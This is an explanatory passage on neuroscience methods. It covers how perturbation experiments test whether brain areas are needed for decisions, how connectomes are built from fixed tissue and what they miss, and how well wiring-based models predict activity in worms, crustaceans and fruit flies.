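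The results show that slow blood signals contain a good deal of information about the meaning of what someone hears or imagines, but they show much less about how the brain understands language. The team could recover most of the decoded word sequences from the prefrontal region alone, or from a region where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet. Both regions may be needed for understanding, or one may receive the result from the other, and the decoder would work equally well in either case. The decoder's method of guessing sentences and comparing predicted scans is also not a serious theory of how a listener understands speech. It is even uncertain what kind of content decoders recover. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which studied eight people with a different decoding method, found that current decoders captured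 syntax better than meaning.

### Ways of interfering with a brain area

To find out whether behaviour depends on a region, researchers perturb it.

| Method | What it does | Duration | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Destroys tissue | Permanent | Can cut fibres that only pass through; the brain may reorganise |
| Cooling | Stops neurons firing | Minutes to hours | Cold spreads to neighbouring tissue |
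| Drugs | Muscimol, for example, silences cell bodies but spares passing fibres | Hours | Cannot be switched off between trials |
| Microstimulation | Makes neurons fire with a small current | Milliseconds to seconds | Also excites fibres and connected areas |
| Optogenetics | Switches genetically modified neurons on or off with light | Milliseconds to seconds | Needs a foreign gene; light scatters in tissue |

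Optogenetics uses light-sensitive proteins such as channelrhodopsin, a channel that lets ions into a neuron under blue light and makes the neuron fire. If only inhibitory neurons carry it, the light silences the cells around them. Experimenters can silence cells on randomly chosen trials and compare those with ordinary trials from the same few minutes, whereas with a drug they usually have to compare whole sessions.

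### A strong signal that monkeys could do without

The ramping neurons that seem to add up evidence for a decision are best known from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the monkey's parietal cortex. In the usual account, they get this evidence from the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas and then silenced each in turn. The monkeys watched a moving pattern and reported its direction by looking at one of two targets.

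Katz and colleagues used choice probability to measure how closely a neuron's firing followed the decision. Choice probability is the chance that, given two trials with the same stimulus but opposite choices, the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in its preferred choice. A value of 0.5 means no relationship. The team then injected muscimol where it had found the most typical neurons, and used electrodes to check that the neurons there had fallen silent.

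| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, not significant |

The monkeys needed MT, the area with the weak signal. Their performance recovered when the experimenters moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons did not cover, so the drug had not simply made the animals drowsy. Silencing LIP didn't noticeably bias the monkeys towards one target either. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2% to 9% for the loss of sensitivity after silencing LIP. A small effect is therefore possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of silencing MT.

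The injections in LIP did have some effect in another task, in which two targets flashed and the monkeys could later look towards either. With LIP silenced, they chose the target on the side opposite the injection 9% less often, and their eye movements became less accurate. Katz and colleagues therefore suggest that LIP's decision signals may be feedback from elsewhere or a by-product of long training. They also leave open the possibility that LIP takes part in decisions alongside other areas that can support them without it.

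Some experiments are now designed to separate feedback from local computation directly. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice probability in the local field potential before and after silencing spikes in MT or in V4, another visual area. Since the local field potential mainly reflects a region's input, any decision signal that remains when local neurons stop firing probably comes from outside the region.

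### Movement signals across the mouse's cortex

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, made the same kind of comparison across the whole upper surface of the cortex. Mice turned a wheel towards the stronger of two striped patterns, or held it still if no pattern appeared. The team filmed the cortex with calcium imaging, analysed silicon-probe recordings of 5,898 cortical neurons, and silenced 52 sites one at a time by shining a laser through the skull.

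| Region | Neurons signalling the stimulus | Neurons signalling movement | Effect of silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25.2% | 2.8% | Choices shifted away from the opposite side by 35% |
| Secondary motor cortex | 5.6% | 12.0% | Choices shifted away from the opposite side by 22% |
| Primary motor cortex | Rare or absent | 15.3% | Mice moved as often; peak wheel speed fell by 21% |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | Rare or absent | 20.1% | Mice moved as often |

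Silencing the primary motor cortex didn't change how often the mouse moved, even at nearly three times the usual laser power. Recordings alone would have suggested that the area helps decide whether to move, because its activity differed strongly between trials with and without movement, and the difference appeared before the movement. The activity may control details of the paw's movement, accompany fidgeting and changes of posture, or be a copy of a command issued elsewhere. Few neurons in the imaged cortex predicted which way the mouse would turn, so Zatka-Haas and colleagues suspect that deeper structures make the choice.

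For the stimulus signals, recording and silencing agreed closely. The better a site's activity revealed a stimulus on the opposite side, the more silencing that site biased the mouse's choices. Very short pulses of silencing showed that the visual cortex made its contribution by about 130 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared and the secondary motor cortex by about 174, close to the times when their stimulus signals peaked.

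The team then tried to predict the effects of silencing from the imaging data. In their model, the odds of turning left rather than holding still depend on activity in the visual cortex (V) and the secondary motor cortex (M), on the right (R) and left (L) sides of the brain:

ln[P(left) / P(still)] = a + b₁V_R + b₂V_L + c₁M_R + c₂M_L

An equation of the same form covers right turns. The fitted value of b₂ was negative, meaning that activity on each side of the visual cortex made turns towards that side less likely. Both values of c were positive. The model therefore predicts that setting V to zero on one side will lead to more turns in the wrong direction, and that setting M to zero will mainly make the mouse hold still. New silencing experiments broadly confirmed both predictions. But Zatka-Haas and colleagues had put only these two regions into the model because their earlier silencing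 experiments had shown that they mattered, and the recordings would not have justified leaving out the motor cortex.

### When silencing misleads

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) challenged Katz and colleagues' result for LIP in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, three with muscimol and one with a drug that acted on a genetically introduced receptor. During the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often. In sessions with a clear effect, they were right on about 60% of trials when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100% when the other target was correct.

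The bias then faded and had almost gone after about 500 trials, even though the neurons were still silent. In the muscimol experiments, the bias also weakened from one session to the next, so other parts of the brain had apparently learned to compensate. Two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side when tested at the end, which suggests they had compensated only for the trained task. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that an area can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it.

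Compensation could partly explain why Katz and colleagues found so little effect. They looked for changes within and across sessions and saw none. They also placed both targets on the same side, to make it harder for the other half of the brain to help, and again found no clear effect. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that they silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue, and that neighbouring LIP neurons might have taken over more quickly in the earlier study. They also think that Katz and colleagues' conspicuous motion stimulus gave monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time. Settling this would require repeating one team's task with the other's injections. LIP's role may also depend on the task. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* describes work by David Freedman's group in which silencing LIP showed that it helps monkeys evaluate visual stimuli when they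 sort them into categories and respond with an arm movement.

The opposite error is also possible, because silencing one area can disturb others. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in eye movements, slightly slowed the build-up of activity in LIP. If behaviour changes in such an experiment, either area could be responsible. Microstimulation is more prone to this problem because the current can travel along fibres in both directions. An earlier experiment had shown that stimulating LIP biases decisions, but Katz and colleagues argue that the spread of activity leaves several explanations open. Timing can help rule some out. Zatka-Haas and colleagues doubt that silencing the secondary motor cortex affected behaviour by disturbing the visual cortex, because it did the most harm about 50 milliseconds after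 the point at which silencing the visual cortex stopped having any effect.

Perturbations also put the brain into states it would rarely or never reach by itself. Muscimol can keep several millimetres of cortex silent for hours, and an electric current makes neurons fire together regardless of what they normally signal. Suppose that area B responds only when its total input exceeds 10 units. Area A always supplies 6, and area C supplies between 2 and 8 depending on the stimulus. Silencing A stops B from responding, so the animal fails the task even though A carried no information about the stimulus. Giving B a constant 6 units from another source would restore the behaviour. If an animal in a real experiment still failed after this replacement, that would be better evidence that B needed a changing signal from A.

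## What does a connectome from fixed tissue record, and what does it lose?

Silencing a brain area can show that behaviour depends on it, but not which neurons carry its signals to the rest of the brain. A connectome shows the routes signals could take, although every step in making one can add errors.

### From living tissue to images

Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of losing its blood supply. Fixatives such as formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde stop this by linking proteins together, which holds the cells roughly in their original shape. In animals, researchers usually pump the fixative through the blood vessels. That isn't possible with people, so Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, used tissue that surgeons had just removed to reach a diseased area underneath. Their sample, H01,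 is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy.

Unstained tissue gives almost no contrast in an electron microscope. Researchers therefore stain it with heavy metals such as osmium and lead, which scatter electrons strongly and bind well to membranes, making the outline of every cell visible. They then harden the tissue in resin so they can cut it into extremely thin slices.

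Most large projects slice the block with a diamond knife. H01 yielded 5,019 sections averaging 33.9 nanometres thick. A microscope with 61 electron beams imaged them at 4 nanometres per pixel, and the images of one section alone took up more than 300 gigabytes. The alternative is to mill the block with an ion beam, which shaves off a few nanometres at a time so that the microscope can image each fresh surface.

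Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, compare the two approaches in the fruit fly. An earlier map of part of the brain, the "hemibrain", was made by milling and has voxels 8 nanometres wide in all three directions. But milling was slower and more expensive, and the hemibrain team had to cut the brain into slabs 20 micrometres thick and stitch the images back together. Dorkenwald and colleagues' own map, FlyWire, uses images of slices 40 nanometres thick.

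In slices of this kind, Bates, Phelps and colleagues could see branches less than 200 nanometres wide, the gaps at synapses, and the vesicles that hold the chemical transmitter a neuron releases there (*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, 2026). A vesicle is about 40 nanometres across, roughly the thickness of a slice. The images are therefore much sharper within a slice than from one slice to the next.

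### From images to neurons

Slices stretch and shift a little, so software first has to align them. For H01, the software compared small patches of neighbouring slices, measured how far each patch had moved, and warped the images to match.

Next, a neural network identifies which pixels belong to the same cell. In H01, the network started from a seed point inside a cell and filled outwards until it reached the edge. FlyWire's network detected the boundaries between cells, an older method that needs less computation.

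The H01 software then joined the resulting fragments into neurons. Joining too few leaves one neuron in several pieces (a split error), and joining too many combines pieces of different cells (a merge error). Shapson-Coe and colleagues compared two settings on 104 cells. The setting that joined fragments more readily needed 400 merge corrections and 238 split corrections per cell, and the more conservative one needed 257 and 504. They used the conservative version for their analyses, although it needed more corrections in total. Merges can do more harm because they give a neuron another cell's connections, while splits only leave some out.

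Other networks detect synapses. In H01 they missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and about 3% of their detections were false. They also sometimes misclassified one kind as the other. Correcting for these errors raised the inhibitory share of the synapse count from 26% to 33%.

Finally, people inspect the neurons in three dimensions, cut wrong joins and reattach loose pieces. For FlyWire this took an estimated 33 person-years. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, the work involved more than 76 laboratories, 287 researchers and volunteers from the public.

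As a check, Dorkenwald and colleagues had 826 neurons proofread again. The first version scored 99.2% for agreement with the second, measured by volume. This measure gives little weight to errors in the thinnest twigs, which take up little space but carry most of a fly neuron's incoming synapses. The software found about 130 million synapses in the brain. The sending side belonged to a proofread neuron in 93.7% of cases, but the receiving side did in only 44.7%. Multiplying the two gives 42% of the synapses, which matches the 54.5 million in the finished map.

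To filter out false connections, Dorkenwald and colleagues usually count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses. If each synapse independently has a 42% chance of making it into the map, a connection with 20 synapses has a 97% chance of reaching the threshold, but one with 10 has only a 42% chance. In practice, a missing twig removes several synapses at once, so strong connections are somewhat more likely to fall below the threshold than this calculation suggests. Further proofreading would improve the map slowly, since raising the 44.7% to 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 additional fragments.

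### Why long axons break

Suppose that errors occur at random along a neuron's branches, at an average rate of λ per millimetre. The chance that a length L contains no error is

P = exp(−λL)

The table applies this to three lengths. The first two are the median and near-maximum total branch lengths of neurons that lie entirely within the fly's brain. The third is a realistic length for a mouse neuron whose axon reaches distant parts of the brain.

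| Total length | One error per mm | One error per 10 mm | One error per 100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 mm | 50% intact | 93% intact | 99% intact |
| 19 mm | Practically none | 15% intact | 83% intact |
| 100 mm | Practically none | 0.005% intact | 37% intact |

An axon that runs straight through slices 40 nanometres thick crosses 25,000 of them per millimetre. One error per 10 millimetres is therefore one error in 250,000 steps from slice to slice, but at that rate only about one in 22,000 of the longest axons, which run 100 millimetres, would be traced without error. If such an axon didn't branch and all the errors were splits, an average of 10 millimetres would remain attached to the cell body. To keep 90% of these axons whole, the error rate would have to fall to about one per metre.

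A split error near the tip of a branch loses a few synapses, while one near the cell body can lose nearly all of the cell's synapses. Someone still has to find the serious errors. If each of the 761 corrections per cell in H01 took 30 seconds, one cell would take more than six hours. The sample contains about 16,000 neurons, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, so correcting them all would take about 50 person-years. Software can now do part of this work. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes one tool that uses the three-dimensional shapes of the neurons.

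### The maps so far

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Published | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | About 10,000 | 1986, with later revisions | Over a decade, traced by hand |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | About 3,000 | About 500,000 | 2023 | Years of mostly manual tracing |
| Adult fruit fly, brain (FlyWire) | 139,255 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons | 2024 | 33 person-years of proofreading |
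| Adult fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (BANC) | 155,916 | Around 100 million | Preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026 | 38.6 person-years of proofreading |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ (H01) | About 16,000 | 150 million detected | 2024 | Mostly automatic |

Earlier projects mapped the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, separately from the brain, so researchers could follow only a minority of the neurons that run between the two. In BANC, researchers can follow them within one animal. Bates and colleagues also linked many of BANC's neurons to particular muscles, sense organs and internal organs. BANC lacks the lamina, the outermost part of the fly's visual system, which has about 9,400 neurons. The LIMES Institute's *The complete central nervous system connectome of the fruit fly* mentions a separate map of a male fly's nervous system as a source for comparison.

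BANC is larger than FlyWire, but its connections are less complete. The synapse detector missed 22% of real synapses, and 13% of its detections were false. Only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides. At that rate, a connection with 20 synapses would show fewer than four on average. The relative strengths of connections seem better preserved than the counts, since connections between matched cell types agreed well with those in earlier maps.

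H01 has more synapses than either fly map but is much less useful for tracing a circuit from start to finish. It covers one-millionth of a human brain, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*. Because the slab is only 0.17 millimetres thick, many axons extend beyond it. Dorkenwald and colleagues would not call H01 a connectome, because they reserve the word for a map of an entire nervous system or at least an entire brain.

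### What a whole mouse brain would take

*On human nanoscale synaptome* describes imaging a single cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which took 26,500 sections, five microscopes and almost six months, and produced more than 2 petabytes of data. A whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so the same five microscopes would need nearly 250 years to image it at that pace, and the images would fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

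Proofreading could be an even bigger obstacle. Proofreading FlyWire took about 28 minutes of human work per neuron, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. At that rate, the mouse's 75 million neurons would take about 18,000 person-years, or $900 million at $50,000 per person-year. Mouse neurons are also longer than fly neurons, so there are more places for errors.

Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, argue that new methods could soon cut the cost of a map from a projected billion dollars to nearer $30 million, or 40 cents per neuron for imaging, computing and corrections together. They are making the case for such a project, and their estimate depends on methods that nobody has yet combined at this scale.

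One of these methods expands the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve it. Light microscopes normally blur details less than about 200 nanometres apart. LICONN, which a team from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google published in 2025, embeds the tissue in a gel and swells it about 16 times in each direction, so two membranes 20 nanometres apart end up about 320 nanometres apart. The team traced neurons and synapses in small pieces of mouse brain, and used fluorescent labels to identify particular molecules in the same tissue, which ordinary electron microscopy can't do.

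Marblestone and Payne also count on protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of proteins. Software that loses an axon at a damaged slice could find the same barcode on the other side and reconnect the pieces. That would weaken the exponential effect of length, because a single break would no longer cut off everything beyond it.

Electron microscopy remains part of the plan. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds several mouse projects through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, including one that mills thicker slices to combine the strengths of both methods (NINDS, *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects*). An intermediate goal is to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of the brain (Allen Institute, *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*). Several teams lost federal grants when the US government cut Harvard's funding in 2025 (The Transmitter, *Multisite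 connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*). NIH has since reopened applications for scalable mapping technology, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027 (*BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*), so the tools for mapping a whole mouse brain are still in development.

### What the images show, and what researchers infer

The images show a neuron's shape, where it touches other neurons, whether a contact has the vesicles and thickened membrane of a chemical synapse, and how large the synapse is. These are observations, although the software can get them wrong. The synapse's transmitter and strength must be inferred.

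In the mammalian cortex, the shape of a synapse is a good clue to its effect. *Study of the Size and Shape of Synapses* explains that synapses with a thick density on the receiving side are generally excitatory, while those with a thinner one are inhibitory. For flies, researchers train a neural network on synapses whose transmitter they know, then use it to predict the transmitter at the others. FlyWire's predictions cover six transmitters and are accurate overall, but any single prediction may be wrong. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore pool the predictions for all of a neuron's outgoing synapses and assume that the neuron releases only one of the six transmitters, although some fly neurons release more than one.

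Even a correctly identified transmitter doesn't determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits, because that depends on the receiving neuron's receptors. Glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter in the mammalian cortex, but Dorkenwald and colleagues treat it as inhibitory in the fly. This general rule comes from other experiments, and the images can't confirm it for a particular synapse.

Electron microscopy offers no direct estimate of synaptic strength, as *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* notes, so researchers use the size or number of synapses as a substitute. Holler and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, tested whether size is a good substitute. They recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex and measured how strongly a spike in one affected the other. Then they found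 all the possible contacts between the two cells with a light microscope and examined them with an electron microscope. Synaptic strength increased linearly with synapse size.

Schuhknecht's doctoral thesis, *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (2019), describes what appears to be the same experiment. Across ten pairs of neurons, the average response ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 millivolts. Its correlation with the total area of the synapses was 0.73, so area accounts for about half of the variation in strength. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger.

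Some of the remaining variation probably comes from how synapses release transmitter. Holler and colleagues estimated that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average, so one spike can release several vesicles, and the number can vary from spike to spike. The electron microscope shows how many vesicles a synapse holds, but not how likely it is to release them.

The number of synapses between two neurons may be a poorer guide to connection strength than the size of those synapses. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that, in recordings from pairs of neurons in rat cortex, the response varied 20-fold but was only weakly related to how many synapses the cells shared. This is a problem for fly maps, which mostly use synapse counts. Dorkenwald and colleagues also note that an inhibitory synapse in some fly neurons can have ten times the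 conductance of an excitatory one. Holler and colleagues' result supports comparing the sizes of similar synapses in mouse cortex, but it doesn't justify treating five inhibitory synapses in a fly as equal to five excitatory ones.

### What fixation removes and distorts

Because fixation ends all activity, researchers can't tell whether a neuron was firing when the animal died or had been silent for an hour. They also can't measure how much dopamine or serotonin surrounded it. They may be able to see the vesicles that store these neuromodulators, but they can't tell how much a neuron had recently released or how far the chemicals had spread.

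Many ion channels are invisible too. These proteins determine how a neuron responds to its inputs, for example whether it fires once or in a long burst. They are about 10 nanometres wide, and heavy-metal stains don't distinguish one kind from another. Two neurons with the same shape and connections could therefore behave differently.

Electrical synapses are also easy to miss. At these synapses, channels span a gap of only a few nanometres between two neurons' membranes and let current pass directly between the cells. FlyWire's images are too coarse to identify them, so its map includes only chemical synapses. The roundworm's map includes both. If a map omits an electrical synapse, two neurons that look unconnected might in fact drive each other.

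Conventional fixation also shrinks the fluid-filled space between cells, often from about a fifth of the brain's volume to only a few per cent. The cells run short of oxygen before the fixative has fully penetrated the tissue, and the pumps that remove sodium from them begin to fail. Sodium and chloride flow in, water follows, and the cells swell until they press against one another. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* reports that the blood vessels in H01 have collapsed and the surrounding parts of astrocytes are swollen, which makes the cells of the vessel walls hard to study. Surgery, as well as fixation, may have contributed to this.

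The swelling probably has little effect on which neurons share a synapse, because proteins hold the two sides together. It matters more for neuromodulators and other substances that travel through the fluid between cells. A model that based the gaps between cells on ordinary electron micrographs would give these substances far too little room to spread. Freezing the tissue quickly under high pressure preserves the gaps much better, but only in samples up to about 0.2 millimetres thick. Some laboratories instead adjust the concentration of salts in the fixative to keep the gaps open, which can also make it easier for software to separate neighbouring cells.

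### One animal at one moment

FlyWire maps the brain of one female fly. Comparing it with the hemibrain, which came from another fly, suggests which features flies share. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* found that the number of neurons of each type was largely stable, and that connections with more than ten synapses, or that supplied over 1% of a neuron's input, were highly conserved. But connection strengths varied surprisingly widely, even within one animal. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, which the fly needs for learning and memory, was also almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in the hemibrain.

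When maps of two animals differ, the animals may really differ, or one of the reconstructions may contain an error. Comparing the left and right sides of one brain gives a baseline, because both sides have the same genes, age and fixation. A difference between flies is more convincing if it exceeds the usual difference between sides. The first map of the roundworm combined data from several worms, so it didn't cleanly show the wiring of any one individual.

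A single map also shows synapses only as they were at fixation, although they change in strength and can appear or disappear over days. A large synapse might result from something the animal learned that morning, or it might have been there since the animal was young. Because fixation kills the animal, nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something. Researchers have to compare trained animals with untrained ones and distinguish any effect of the training from ordinary variation between individuals.

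## Can a brain's activity be predicted from its wiring?

To predict activity from a connectome, a modeller also needs to know how strongly each neuron responds to its input. Models built from wiring have done badly at predicting activity across a roundworm's head, but surprisingly well in two fruit fly circuits. The results differ partly because the models had to predict different things.

### The same wiring with two outcomes

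Imagine a population of neurons that excites itself. Let x be how far its activity is above the resting level, w the strength of its connections to itself, g its gain (how strongly the neurons respond to a given input), and τ the time over which activity fades without feedback. Then

τ dx/dt = −x + g w x

The first term on the right pulls the activity back towards rest, and the second is the feedback. After a brief push to a level x₀, the activity follows

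x(t) = x₀ × exp[(gw − 1) t/τ]

Suppose that w is 0.8 and τ is 10 milliseconds. With a gain of 1, the feedback doesn't quite replace what is lost, and only 14% of the push remains after 100 milliseconds. With the same wiring but a gain of 1.5, the activity grows more than sevenfold in that time and keeps growing until the neurons reach their maximum firing rate.

The outcome changes at a gain of 1/w, here 1.25. Even a perfect connectome gives at most w, and only after someone has worked out how much a single synapse counts. Errors in the map can make the prediction wrong even when the gain is known. If the map missed a fifth of the synapses, w would appear to be 0.64, and a modeller would wrongly expect activity to die away at a gain of 1.5.

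### Many circuits, one rhythm

Real circuits have many such unknowns. Some of the best evidence on how much they matter comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of a lobster circuit, with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, and chose each neuron from five or six versions with different ion channels. This produced 20,250,000 circuits (5⁶ × 6⁴), about 20% of which generated bursts in the right order. In a stricter test, they compared 15 features of the rhythm with recordings from 99 lobsters, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within the normal range on all 15.

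The successful circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged across every strength from zero to the maximum, though the seventh nearly always had to be weak.

This result mainly limits inference from activity to wiring, because someone who recorded the rhythm couldn't work out the synapses behind it. Another part of the study is relevant to predicting activity from wiring. When Prinz and colleagues kept all the synapses fixed and swapped the neurons, one circuit produced the correct rhythm, another produced it in the wrong order, a third burst irregularly, and in a fourth two of the three neurons fell silent.

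In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine whether real circuits vary as much as simulated ones. A simulation can show that many settings would work, but not that lobsters use them. This objection matters less for predicting activity, because even if lobsters keep their neurons' properties within narrow limits, a modeller still has to find out what those properties are. A later study of 100 model circuits with similar rhythms, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, suggests that changes to neurons' intrinsic conductances disrupt a rhythm more than changes to their synaptic conductances do. Intrinsic conductances come from a neuron's ion channels, which a connectome doesn't show.

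In the living animal, these properties also change from one moment to the next. Neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. Some synapses have almost no effect until a neuromodulator strengthens them, and some neurons switch from the pyloric rhythm to a different one that moves the teeth of the stomach. One fixed set of connections can therefore produce several patterns of activity, and neuromodulators help determine which one occurs.

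### A direct test in the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal for testing predictions from wiring, since researchers have had its connectome for decades. Early on, they used it to look for the circuit behind the worm's response to touch, and found that the number of synapses was a poor guide to which connections mattered. The sensory neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential for the worm to accelerate away, and the sensory neurons connect to it through two electrical and two chemical synapses.

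Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested neurons throughout the worm's head. They bred worms in which every neuron carried a light-sensitive protein and a calcium sensor. A focused laser activated one neuron every 30 seconds, for half a second or less, while a microscope filmed the others. By pooling data from 113 worms, the team measured responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all pairs in the head.

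For each pair of neurons, Randi and colleagues tested whether the second responded to the first more reliably than chance would explain. Only 1,310 pairs (6%) passed. For some of the others, there was convincing evidence that no signal got through, but many had too little data to tell. A functional connection in this sense can run through several neurons, and the shortest anatomical route between neurons in the pairs that passed averaged 2.1 steps.

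Directly wired pairs of neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs farther apart in the wiring, so the wiring carried information about the responses. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

Comparing synapse counts with responses one pair at a time would be unfair to the connectome, because a stimulated neuron also acts on others through indirect routes. The team therefore built a simulation of the entire network. It took the strengths of the connections from the connectome, estimated their signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and used common assumptions about how fast the neurons respond. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. To score the predictions overall, the team used

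R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after the team rescaled its predictions to fit the data as well as possible.

Randi and colleagues tested whether the model failed because its connections had the wrong signs and strengths. They fitted both to the measurements, allowing only connections found in the connectome, and agreement improved but remained poor. Missing electrical synapses can't be the explanation either, because the worm's map includes them.

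### Signals that bypass the synapses

The map leaves out communication by neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release from dense-core vesicles. Neuropeptides can drift through the fluid to cells with no synapse nearby. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with defects in this kind of release. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly.

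The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak. The simulation predicted that stimulating RID would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants, and they have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

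The team also found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but demonstrably unconnected in the mutants, about 4% of the 1,310 functional connections. That is probably an underestimate, because the search excluded pairs that communicate through both neuropeptides and synapses. The signals between these 53 pairs were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second. Neuropeptides can therefore act much like ordinary transmitters, as well as slowly adjusting how readily neurons fire.

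Neuropeptides probably explain only part of the failure, since the model also did badly in the mutants. The simulation may have been wrong about timing or about how neurons combine their inputs, and a better one might predict more from the same connectome. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates the same stimulation experiment in a core group of neurons and compares the results with the atlas. The worms were also immobilised during the recordings, and the added genes slowed their crawling from 0.15 to 0.02 millimetres a second. Randi and colleagues caution that signals may spread differently in normal animals, and that neuropeptides may matter less in larger brains, where they have farther to drift.

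Synapse counts were poor predictors of which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm. The simulation was somewhat better, and the measured responses to stimulation were the best.

### A whole-brain model of the fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a much simpler kind of simulation from the FlyWire connectome and got much better results. Each of its 127,400 neurons has a voltage that drifts back to its resting value between inputs. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike changes the voltage of the next neuron in proportion to

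± W × number of synapses

The sign of each connection comes from the transmitter that software predicted for the sending neuron. The model uses one value, W, for the strength of every synapse, although real fly synapses vary in strength. W is the only free parameter, and the other electrical properties come from earlier studies. The model has no neuromodulation, and all its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them.

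Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a jointed feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths across the brain, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100.

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them can activate MN9. A harder test covered 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region. The team activated each type with light in living flies and compared the outcome with a simulation in which that type fired 50 times a second.

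| | Proboscis lifted in real flies | No movement in real flies |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted none | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That figure slightly overstates its predictive ability, because only 14 types had any effect, and a model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%. The positive predictions are better evidence. Ten of the 11 types predicted to trigger the movement did so, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that did. The result also depends on how fast the simulated neurons fire. At 200 spikes a second, the model wrongly predicted that five more types would trigger the movement.

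Some of the model's errors are easy to trace to what it omits. A cell type called Phantom triggers the movement in real flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that drives MN9. In a real fly, Phantom may silence the second neuron and so allow the third to fire. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing.

Another type, Usnea, has a strong effect in real flies but none in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it uses neuropeptides. They reduced the activity in Usnea alone of a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, and this affected feeding much as silencing the cells did. Signals outside the wiring therefore seem to matter in flies as well as in worms.

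### Adding a task to the wiring

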